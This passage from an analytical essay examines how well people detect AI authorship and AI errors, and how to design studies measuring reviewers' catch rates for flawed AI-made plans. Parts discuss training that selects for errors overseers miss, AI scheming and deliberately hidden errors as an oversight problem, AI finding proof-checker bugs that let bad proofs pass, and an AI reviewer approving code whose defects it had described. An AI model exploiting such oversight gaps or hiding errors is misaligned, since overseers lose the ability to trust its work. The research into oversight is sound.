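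*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of the same papers largely flagged different paragraphs. A person working with an AI critic can therefore cover more than either would alone, as long as the person still reads the paper and doesn't just check the AI's list.

An AI critic can also find a defect and still approve the flawed work. *EduPanel*'s experts often left their scores unchanged after noticing an error, and *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI reviewers. In one setting, Claude Haiku approved 28 faulty code changes, including 16 whose defects it had described in its own reviews. Someone who read the full reviews, rather than only the verdicts, might have stopped those 16 changes.

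### Checking the critic

People using an AI critic have to judge whether its objections are valid, which can be easier than finding errors unaided. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts read 29 AI-written proofs that an AI checker had marked as wrong, along with the checker's explanations. They confirmed 26 of the errors and rejected three. In those three, the checker had marked the proof wrong for omitting a case that the statement to be proved didn't require.

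So 90% of the checker's objections were valid, but that isn't the share of errors it caught. To calculate that share, the experts would also have had to find the errors in the proofs it passed. They checked a sample of 18 of the 371 proofs it had classed as valid but different from the human version, which is too few to find rare errors reliably.

Confirming an objection can still take more work than people are willing to do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Some were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper and found inconsistencies in it. But one wrote that they hadn't checked the AI's claim against the code, and another, who hadn't read all of the code, thought the AI seemed to be right. In several comments, the expert reported using Claude Code, another AI tool,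 to check the claim, so their verdict was only as reliable as that tool.

In mathematics, software can take over much of the checking. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that mathematicians who publish AI-generated proofs should also provide a version in a formal language, so that a program can verify every step. Readers would still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, but they would no longer have to search a long argument for a subtle gap. The paper also warns that AI models have found bugs in proof checkers that let a defective proof pass. Most of what people review, such as medical advice or a lesson plan, has no formal version that a program could check.

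### Comparing model generations

Few of these measurements compare models of different generations. The closest is an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people from the same pool looked for flaws in summaries by five models of increasing ability. They found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in less than 70% of the best models'. As with the marks in Scarecrow, the drop could mean that flaws became rarer, harder to notice, or both.

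Another result suggests that the flaws did become harder to find, at least for AI critics. Saunders and colleagues excluded flawless summaries by looking only at those in which a person had found a flaw, and AI critics still wrote fewer helpful criticisms of the better models' summaries. This sample leaves out every summary whose flaws people missed, so it can't show how the human catch rate changed. The larger critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise, so a reviewer with an up-to-date AI critic might have found more flaws even as they became subtler.

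Ordering different studies by date doesn't reveal a trend either. Unaided people found 27% of the intended flaws in the 2022 summaries, and experts caught 44% of the planted errors in *EduPanel* in 2026. The higher rate may not reflect progress, because people had designed the summary flaws to be hard to find, while the *EduPanel* errors were wrong scores of two to four points. Within single studies, the catch rate ranged from 29% to 55% with the size of the error and from 39% to 69% with its type. Differences that large could easily hide a real change between generations or create the appearance of one.

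*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect the detection of AI errors to decline. It argues that when AI systems do research on how to make AI safe, their errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know how to look for. Training could also select for errors that reviewers miss, and a large volume of AI-written research could leave less time to check each piece. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is some evidence for the point about training, although its flaws make the size of the effect in practice uncertain. The 2026 paper's forecast is based on argument rather than measurement, and the paper also says that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch.

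The available data show that people often miss AI errors when they know an AI wrote the text, and that a change in the model can make this worse. The data don't establish how the share of errors people catch has changed between model generations. Measuring this would require comparable reviewers to check work by successive models with the same time and help, and researchers would have to know how many errors each model's work contained.

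## How far the two kinds of detection are linked

Researchers have documented the decline in authorship detection far better than any decline in error detection. Even if the two are separate abilities, they could decline together. A single change in AI models might make both kinds of detection harder, or people might check a text more carefully when they realise that an AI wrote it. In either case, readers' failure to recognise AI writing would be some evidence that they also miss more of its errors.

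### Changes in models that could affect both

Greater consistency in AI text is the clearest reason both kinds of detection can decline together. Players in the game run by Dugan and colleagues did well when they treated contradictions as a sign that GPT-2 had written the text. Training for human approval can remove contradictions without making the answer correct, as in the reading task of Wen and colleagues. Readers then lose a sign of both machine authorship and error.

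Such training might also teach models to sound human. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* that if raters prefer text they believe a person wrote, models trained on their ratings will adapt to that preference. But in their experiment, raters' accuracy at telling which of two texts was human was already close to chance, so such training may have had few detectable differences left to remove.

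Polished writing can make mistakes look plausible. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 prompts about real events, everyday problems such as a delayed bus, and things that don't exist. The evaluators tended to favour long, formal answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. One prompt asked about a trip to Japan in mid-May to see the cherry blossom. Le Chat recommended festivals that would be over by then and said so only at the end. The evaluators rarely objected to such misplaced information.

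In the last round, the evaluators only had to report errors. None objected when Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education didn't exist, then listed other changes UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues count this as a missed error, although some readers would call the answer helpful.

The study had only three evaluators, all from the research team, so it offers examples rather than an estimate of how often evaluators catch errors. The researchers also had no plainly written versions of the same answers for comparison, so they can't show that polished writing caused the evaluators to miss errors. The evaluators knew that chatbots had written everything, so they didn't have to guess authorship.

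Polished writing can also reveal that an answer came from AI, as it did for most of the programmers in the Stack Overflow study. If models wrote longer and more formal answers, such readers might miss more errors but recognise AI authorship more easily. The persona in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests helped GPT-4.5 pass as a person, but there is no obvious reason it would make a false claim harder to spot. Only some changes in models, such as greater consistency, should make both AI authorship and AI errors harder to detect.

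### Whether recognising an AI leads people to check

Knowing that an AI wrote a text could help readers find its errors because AI has characteristic faults. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students about errors they had met in AI answers. Of the 87 comments that described a problem, nearly a quarter were about incorrect or non-existent sources. A reader who knows about this fault can look up the references, which takes little time and no knowledge of the subject. They might not do this if they thought a colleague had written the text.

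Many people say they check AI answers. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing the answer with other sources. The 75% may be too high because people can overstate how careful they are, and the 25% may be too low because people who compare sources don't always think to mention it.

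Many respondents said they checked because AI makes mistakes or because they don't trust it. But others said they trusted AI and so didn't check, in one case because it "has access to the entire internet". So recognising an AI author can also make a reader less careful.

Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip the check when all of an answer's errors are hard to spot. This can happen even though they know an AI wrote the answer.

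Programmers also report being stricter with AI code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review code changes by people and by AI. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI changes. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI change, while 19.4% would block a human one. Blocking more changes for the same level of doubt is a shift in response bias. But 55.2% also said working through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence for an AI change, compared with 28.5% for a human one, and that kind of checking could improve sensitivity.

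The best evidence that knowing the author helps people find errors comes from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 28 students repaired faulty code written by Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and only half were told where it came from. The informed group did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. One participant reported paying more attention to the logic of AI code because they expected AI to be weaker at logic and people to be weaker at details.

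Of the 14 students who weren't told that an AI had written the code, 11 didn't realise it, although Copilot was running in the program they were using. Participants called some of the faults "ridiculous", such as code that gave a lion a beak. People can evidently work on an AI's errors for some time without suspecting that an AI made them.

The students were repairing code they knew to be faulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning also causes false alarms. But repairing a bug requires finding a real one, so greater suspicion alone can't explain better repairs. With only 14 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

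### What labels do to error detection

Experiments with authorship labels can test on a larger scale whether knowing the author helps people find errors. If it does, a label should widen the gap between their ratings of correct and incorrect content. If the label only makes them trust everything less, both ratings should fall by about the same amount.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments in which nearly 5,000 people saw true and false headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, labelling the ChatGPT headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The effect was similar for true and false headlines, and people also trusted human headlines less when they carried an AI label. A label saying that a headline was false had a larger effect,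 lowering its perceived accuracy by 0.58 points.

In the second experiment, the AI label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style. Participants who got no explanation reacted much like those who were told that AI had written everything. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that AI labels lowered perceived accuracy, but their other effects were limited.

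Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, measured sensitivity directly. They showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts, each with a claim and a picture. Half the claims were true and half were false, and half the pictures in each group were AI-generated. Sensitivity (d′) in telling true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels on the pictures and 0.41 with them. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but labels didn't improve sensitivity.

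Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut. They rejected 84.9% of false claims shown with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But the groups that saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI pictures and believed more false claims with human-made ones. Average response bias didn't change significantly, probably because greater suspicion of some posts offset greater trust in others. The whole survey took a median of ten minutes, less than half a minute per post, so few participants can have looked anything up.

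In this experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the claim was true. In other settings, distrusting labelled content can be sensible if AI content is wrong more often, as in the Hannover study, but that distrust doesn't help a reader tell which AI texts are wrong.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly even a false label can affect judgment. Raters compared human and AI versions of a text and chose the more readable paragraph, the better news summary or the more persuasive argument. The pairs had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The table shows the share of votes for the text that a person had actually written.

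| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuading | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Raters preferred whichever text was labeled "Human Generated". These preferences are not judgments about errors. The researchers noticed no invented facts in a sample of the AI's paragraphs and summaries, so the labeling probably lowered raters' opinion of texts that contained few errors.

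Labels don't always have even this effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

Code reviewers have more opportunity to check than people reading headlines, but labels made little difference to them either. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

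In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a note on whether its author had used AI and whether the author was junior or senior. The engineers rated code by supposedly junior authors lower, but the AI information had no detectable effect on their ratings or on the number of comments they wrote. Butler and colleagues don't report how many bugs the engineers found, and the number of comments is only a rough measure of how thoroughly they checked the code.

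Some engineers may have overlooked the AI note, but at least some noticed it, since they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the note and in 7 of 236 on code without it. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code. In an earlier study that Butler and colleagues cite, reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools marked down AI-assisted programmers, while those who had adopted them hardly did. If this holds more widely, knowing the author may matter less as AI use becomes normal.

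Even if recognising AI authorship helps readers find errors, its effect on the overall catch rate is limited. Suppose readers catch 50% of errors in texts they recognise as AI-written and 40% in AI texts they take for human. In the earlier model of the reader's verdict, readers recognised 51% of texts by the older AI and 14.5% of texts by the newer one. If errors are equally common in recognised and unrecognised texts, the catch rate falls from 45.1% to 41.5%. The drop is less than four points because it equals the 36.5-point fall in recognition multiplied by the ten-point benefit of recognising the author.

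The link disappears when someone declares where the text came from, as EU law now requires in many cases. In the same example, readers who always know that an AI wrote the text catch 50% of errors no matter how human it sounds.

### How strong the evidence is

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the two hypotheses start at 50% each, the odds are 1 to 1, so a ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 1, which puts the first hypothesis at 75%.

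Suppose the probability that authorship detection would fall is 0.95 if people's ability to find AI errors is also falling from one model generation to the next, and 0.85 if it isn't. Observing that authorship detection has fallen then multiplies the odds that error detection is falling by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12. This raises a 50% belief to about 53%, and a 20% belief to about 22%.

Both probabilities are assumptions. The second is high because authorship detection can decline for many other reasons, such as AI writing in a more human style. The first is slightly higher because the two declines may share causes, and because readers may skip checks when they don't recognise the author as an AI. The next table shows how other assumptions would change the result.

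| Probability if error detection is falling | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.80 | 79% |

If authorship detection still has a 0.85 probability of falling when error detection holds steady, strengthening the links between them adds little to the evidence. Even if a fall in error detection always brought a fall in authorship detection, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.18. A fall in authorship detection is strong evidence of a fall in error detection only if authorship detection seldom falls when error detection holds steady.

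More studies of authorship detection alone wouldn't solve this problem. They could make us more certain that authorship detection has fallen without telling us much more about why. If ten studies each gave a ratio of 1.12, we couldn't multiply those ratios to get a combined ratio of about 3, because the results wouldn't be independent evidence. AI writing becoming more human in style could explain all ten.

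Finding that authorship detection had not fallen would have been more informative. Under the same assumptions, the probability of that finding is 0.05 if error detection is falling and 0.15 if it isn't. The ratio is one third, so someone who was 50% confident that error detection is falling would drop to 25%.

To justify a higher ratio for the decline, researchers would have to measure both kinds of detection across many changes of model. Suppose error detection fell after 20 changes and didn't fall after another 20. If authorship detection fell in 19 of the first 20 and 17 of the second 20, the ratio would be the 1.12 assumed above. If it fell in 19 of the first 20 and only 5 of the second, the ratio would be 3.8. Loth and colleagues' correlations don't provide these figures, because they compare readers with one another rather than model generations.

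An experiment could also remove the other explanations. Researchers could edit all the texts into one style and keep the number and difficulty of errors the same for each generation of AI. In the earlier mathematical model, suppose that 60% of AI texts and 10% of human texts contain errors, and that both are equally suspicious in style (t = t₀ = 0.1). Readers who catch half the errors then identify authorship with a balanced accuracy of 61%, compared with 52% for readers who catch one in ten. A fall from 61% to 52% would be fairly good evidence of worse error detection, provided that readers still treated errors as a sign of AI.

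Testing error detection directly is much simpler. Suppose reviewers used to catch 60% of planted flaws, and the question is whether they now catch only 40% of comparable ones. A reviewer receives 20 flawed items and catches eight. If each catch is independent, the probability of exactly eight catches is about 18% at a catch rate of 40% and 3.5% at a catch rate of 60%. The number of ways to choose the eight items is the same in both cases and cancels out, leaving:

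Likelihood ratio = (0.4 / 0.6)⁸ × (0.6 / 0.4)¹² = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

This raises a 50% belief in the lower catch rate to about 84%. Other results would change the belief by different amounts, and some would lower it:

| Flaws caught out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in the lower catch rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 8 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 16% |

The two catch rates being compared are also assumptions, and they are far apart. A fall from 60% to 50% would most likely produce ten catches out of 20, which would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raise belief in the decline from 50% to 60%. Detecting a decline that small takes more than 20 flaws. The calculation also assumes that the flaws are equally hard to find, and a lower catch rate could reflect a change in response bias.

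## What to measure when people review plans made by AI

Like the doctors who use DocBot, people who review an AI planner's proposals know that an AI made them. They need to know how likely they are to catch a harmful or unworkable plan and to reject a sound one.

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 would do harm, and the reviewers have a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. They reject 12 of the harmful plans, approve the other eight, and reject 98 sound ones. Only 12 of their 110 rejections are justified. A manager seeing this may well tell the reviewers to reject fewer plans, and more harmful ones will then get through.

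Changing a reviewer's instructions can raise both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B flagged 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and none of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, the same model flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but also 25.6% of the sound ones. Human reviewers may shift similarly if told to be stricter.

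### Why plans are harder to judge than tweets

Readers in Spitale and colleagues' tweet experiment could use common knowledge to spot a false claim, but a plan can be dangerous without containing a false sentence.

An AI planner might have to move a company's customer records to a new database over a weekend. It proposes to copy the records, check the copy, switch the website to the new database and delete the old one. Each step makes sense, but the plan includes no way to return to the old database if the new one fails on Monday, and the check might count the records without comparing their contents. A reviewer can find the first fault only by thinking of a missing step, and the second only by working out what would happen if a few thousand addresses were garbled during copying. Park and colleagues found that people often miss omissions even in short texts.

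Plans also have no answer key. Two competent engineers might disagree about whether a company should keep an old database for another month. Carrying out a plan doesn't fully settle whether it was good, because a reckless plan often works and a careful one sometimes fails through bad luck.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes this difficulty for AI systems that do safety research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but they systematically misjudge others, which the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Its main example is deciding whether the next AI system is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests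 and judge how much the results prove.

According to the paper, AI will likely make some strange errors as well as subtle ones that training has made hard to notice. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

Reviewers who read documents one at a time can also miss errors in how they fit together. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they provide far less evidence than ten independent studies would. Plans can have the same problem, for example when two departments' plans for a power cut are each sound on their own but depend on the same spare generator.

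An AI planner may eventually have more knowledge than its reviewers, and according to the paper, some AI arguments will probably be beyond human understanding. Reviewers could then reject everything they can't follow, but that would rule out the planner's best ideas as well as its worst mistakes.

Professional presentation doesn't help reviewers much in judging a plan made by AI. In a blinded expert review reported in *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI research proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Reviewers who judge a plan by its presentation are therefore relying on something AI does relatively well.

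### How far experts agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts agree about research proposals, which are a kind of plan. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them scored each question's proposals from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

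Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time across all judgments. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. In those cases it was 68%, but they made up only 65 of 353 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from two people. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both, the match rate was 83%. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferences 60% of the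 time.

The 77% therefore measures agreement on the clearest cases, not accuracy. Nobody ran the experiments to find out which proposals were better, and two researchers who overlook the same flaw will agree. An organisation can't use the figure to work out how many harmful plans its experts would catch. To measure that, researchers need plans with known flaws.

### Designing a trend study

A study of whether people catch fewer flaws as planners improve would start by giving several model generations the same tasks and instructions. Each model should write its plans in its own style, because style may be one reason flaws are hard to notice.

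Specialists who won't act as reviewers then check the plans and pick out the sound ones. The researchers should use only tasks on which every generation of model produced a sound plan. Otherwise, the older models' plans would come mostly from easy tasks and the newer models' plans from a mixture of easy and hard ones. However, this restriction leaves out the hardest tasks, where newer models' plans may be most difficult to check.

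Half of the sound plans stay as they are and serve as controls. In the other half, the researchers plant one flaw each, at set levels of severity and subtlety. For the database plan, the flaws might look like this:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | The move takes place on Monday morning, the busiest time of the week | The move interrupts a report that runs automatically every Saturday night |
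| Severe harm | The plan deletes the old records before copying them | The plan deletes the old records after counting the new ones, without comparing their contents |

Specialists have to grade how subtle each flaw is before the reviewers see the plans. If the researchers graded flaws by how many reviewers missed them, "hard" flaws would by definition have a low catch rate in every generation of AI, and the study couldn't detect a decline. The researchers should also plant the same mix of omissions, contradictions, false assumptions and overlooked consequences in each generation's plans.

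The reviewers need similar training and experience, the same time per plan and the same tools, including the same version of any AI critic. Researchers should assign plans to them at random, and no reviewer should see both the sound and the flawed version of a plan. Reviewers should assess plans from all model generations in the same period. If researchers tested one generation each year, they couldn't separate changes in the plans from changes in the reviewers, who may learn from experience or grow complacent. When a new model comes out, researchers can test its plans alongside some of the old ones.

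Reviewers should also see one plan at a time, because spotting the worse of two plans is easier. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could recognise flawed designs for machine-learning experiments. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored each design separately than when it compared a flawed design with the original.

For each plan, the reviewer decides whether to approve it and gives a reason. The verdicts provide the catch rate, the false alarm rate and d′. The reasons show whether a reviewer who rejected a flawed plan had found the planted flaw. If the reviewer objected to something else, the company might correct that and go ahead with the flaw still in place.

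Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents. Besides reviewing the finished work, the developers set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent and watched it as it ran. Someone who helped shape a plan might know its weak points, or might be too attached to it to see them. A study could test this by having only some reviewers take part in the planning.

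### How many plans the study needs

Suppose the true catch rate is 60% for one generation and 50% for the next. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If each reviewer judges one flawed plan, the number of flawed plans needed per generation is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

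Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. The result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385.

Few studies could recruit 385 experts per generation to review one plan each. If each reviewer judges several plans, the study needs fewer people but more plans, because a reviewer tends to be similarly accurate on all of them. With m flawed plans per reviewer, the number of plans has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. The last column of the table assumes ten flawed plans per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1.

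| Catch rates compared | Flawed plans per generation, one per reviewer | Flawed plans per generation, ten per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 179 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 731 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,531 | 2,909 |

For the middle row, 74 reviewers per generation would be enough. These numbers would be lower if the same people reviewed plans from every generation, because differences between reviewers would largely cancel out. Having many people review the same few plans is less useful, since the result might depend on peculiarities of those plans. The table covers only one catch rate at a time, so to detect a ten-point fall for omissions alone, the researchers would need about 385 plans with omissions.

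Detecting a change in d′ takes even more plans. If the false alarm rate stays at 10% while the catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, d′ falls from about 1.5 to 1.3. With 385 flawed and 385 sound plans per generation, the chance of detecting that fall is only about 38%, because estimating the false alarm rate adds uncertainty. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,100 plans of each kind per generation.

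A medium-sized study might therefore show that reviewers approve more flawed plans, but not whether their sensitivity has fallen or only their response bias has changed.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy

One objection to this design is that people can plant only flaws they can think of. The flaws a planner makes by itself may be harder to find, especially if its training has removed the ones people notice. The catch rate for planted flaws could then stay at 60% for years while the rate for the planner's own flaws fell.

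Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected both kinds of flaw, along with measurements of how well experts found some of them.

| Material | Source of the flaws | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Sentences in legal arguments | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 82% | 4% | 2.7 |
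| Short computer programs | Bugs that GPT-4 planted on request | 98% | 1% | 4.4 |

Experts found nearly all the planted bugs and fewer than half of the natural medical errors, as the objection would predict. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The programmers had to supply an input that made a faulty program fail, so they could confirm a bug by testing. The clinicians had internet access and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and whose answers didn't appear on the first page of a Google search.

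The legal arguments also contained natural errors, and the expert found 82% of them. This figure is probably too high, because a sentence counted as flawed only if at least two of three other lawyers had objected to it, which excluded errors that most lawyers miss. Any study of natural errors has this problem, since it can count only the errors that somebody finds.

The clinicians' results also show why reviewers should give reasons. In a test on 125 of the flawed medical answers, a clinician's description of the error matched the reference description in only 34% of cases. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted flaws are partly artificial. They tried to reduce this problem in one set of science questions by asking experts, most with doctorates, to rewrite AI-drafted errors until the errors could fool a non-expert with a search engine.

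*Tampered ML* makes planted flaws hard to notice by keeping the edits small. Ebadian and colleagues reconstructed experiment designs from published papers and had an AI add one flaw to each. The change typically affected about 20 of roughly 1,050 words, or 2%. The most common flaw was a confounded comparison, in which a second factor changes along with the one being tested, so nobody can tell which caused the result. The researchers also removed pairs of original and flawed designs that were easy for AI models, which left 1,858 pairs.

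The subtler the flaws are, however, the less certain it is that they are flaws at all. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the pairs are valid. The checkers confirmed 93% of the pairs that at least two of the three strongest models in the comparison had got right, but only 66% of those that all three had got wrong. When they rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit changed the experiment, but not that it made the experiment clearly worse.

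Mistakes like these could create a false trend. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of real flaws and reject 10% of sound plans. If 14% of the supposedly flawed plans are actually sound, the measured catch rate is 0.86 × 60% + 0.14 × 10%, or 53%. If 34% are sound, it is 43%. Researchers who planted subtler flaws in the newer planners' work might report a ten-point decline even though reviewers were as good as before. Several specialists should check every planted flaw, and the share they judge not to be real flaws should be similar for each generation of planners.

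The checkers in Ebadian and colleagues' study knew that one design in each pair was flawed, so the study didn't measure how well people find the flaws unaided. The researchers also regard the AI models' scores as optimistic. Real proposals may have several connected weaknesses and no sound version for comparison, and sometimes the only way to find out which design is better is to run both.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a more demanding test, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Deliberately hidden errors are probably closer to the ones that would remain after training an AI for human approval. The paper also suggests imitating a planner that knows more than its reviewers by using tasks that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't. The non-specialists act as the reviewers,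 and the specialists provide the right answers.

### Checking real work

Studying natural flaws as well would answer the objection most directly. Reviewers judge unaltered plans before anyone carries them out, and the researchers record the verdicts. Specialists later use the results and a closer examination to determine which plans were flawed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which AI companies would record each defect's severity, how long it took to discover and how much review the work had received.

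The waiting period has to be the same for every generation of planner. If researchers counted all the flaws known today, the newest planner would look best because its flaws would have had the least time to emerge. Nobody carries out rejected plans, so specialists have to examine them on paper or in a simulation. Waiting for the outcome is also no use when a single failure would be catastrophic.

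Bodkin and colleagues propose checking earlier whether people understand the AI-made work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and the people responsible explain it in a meeting. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. If they fail, the company must pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem.

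A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of all work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%.

Auditors could ask the person who approved the database plan what happens if the copy is incomplete. Someone who can't answer probably didn't check, and auditors can learn this without planting a flaw. But people can understand a plan well and still accept its mistaken assumption. Nobody yet knows whether people who pass such audits also catch more flaws. Researchers running a trend study could find out by auditing some of their reviewers.

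Researchers can then compare how often reviewers catch planted and natural flaws across model generations. If the two rates rise and fall together, planted flaws are a reasonable substitute for natural ones. If they don't, the catch rate for planted flaws, like the rate of authorship detection, is convenient to measure but doesn't show how well reviewers catch natural flaws.

### Proofs that software can check

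On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas are quick to compute using only addition and multiplication. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it with two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice. The only difference is that some products get a minus sign in the determinant. The determinant is quick to compute, and the proof shows that the permanent isn't.

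The paper claiming to prove VP ≠ VNP names Claude as its only author. It is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that OpenAI published its own Lean-checked proof less than four hours later.

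Readers don't have to guess who wrote such a proof, and its correctness doesn't depend on how many errors they would notice. Software can also help people confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a separate program confirmed that the theorem in an AI-written proof matched the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean. AI can now write the code, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out, so writing it is no longer much of an obstacle.

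Most plans can't be checked this way because their success depends on facts about the world. Software could verify that the database plan deletes the old records only after making an identical copy, but not that the new system will cope with Monday's customers or that nobody in accounts still uses the old one. To check the whole plan formally, somebody would first have to write down everything that matters about the company and everything that counts as harm. An omission could hide a flaw in the plan, and finding the omission would again depend on human judgment.

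Checking part of a plan with software is still worthwhile because it leaves reviewers more time for the rest, but people may read too much into a passed check. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found AI-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed how risky this is. A trend study should therefore show reviewers the results of automatic checks and plant many of its flaws outside what those checks cover.
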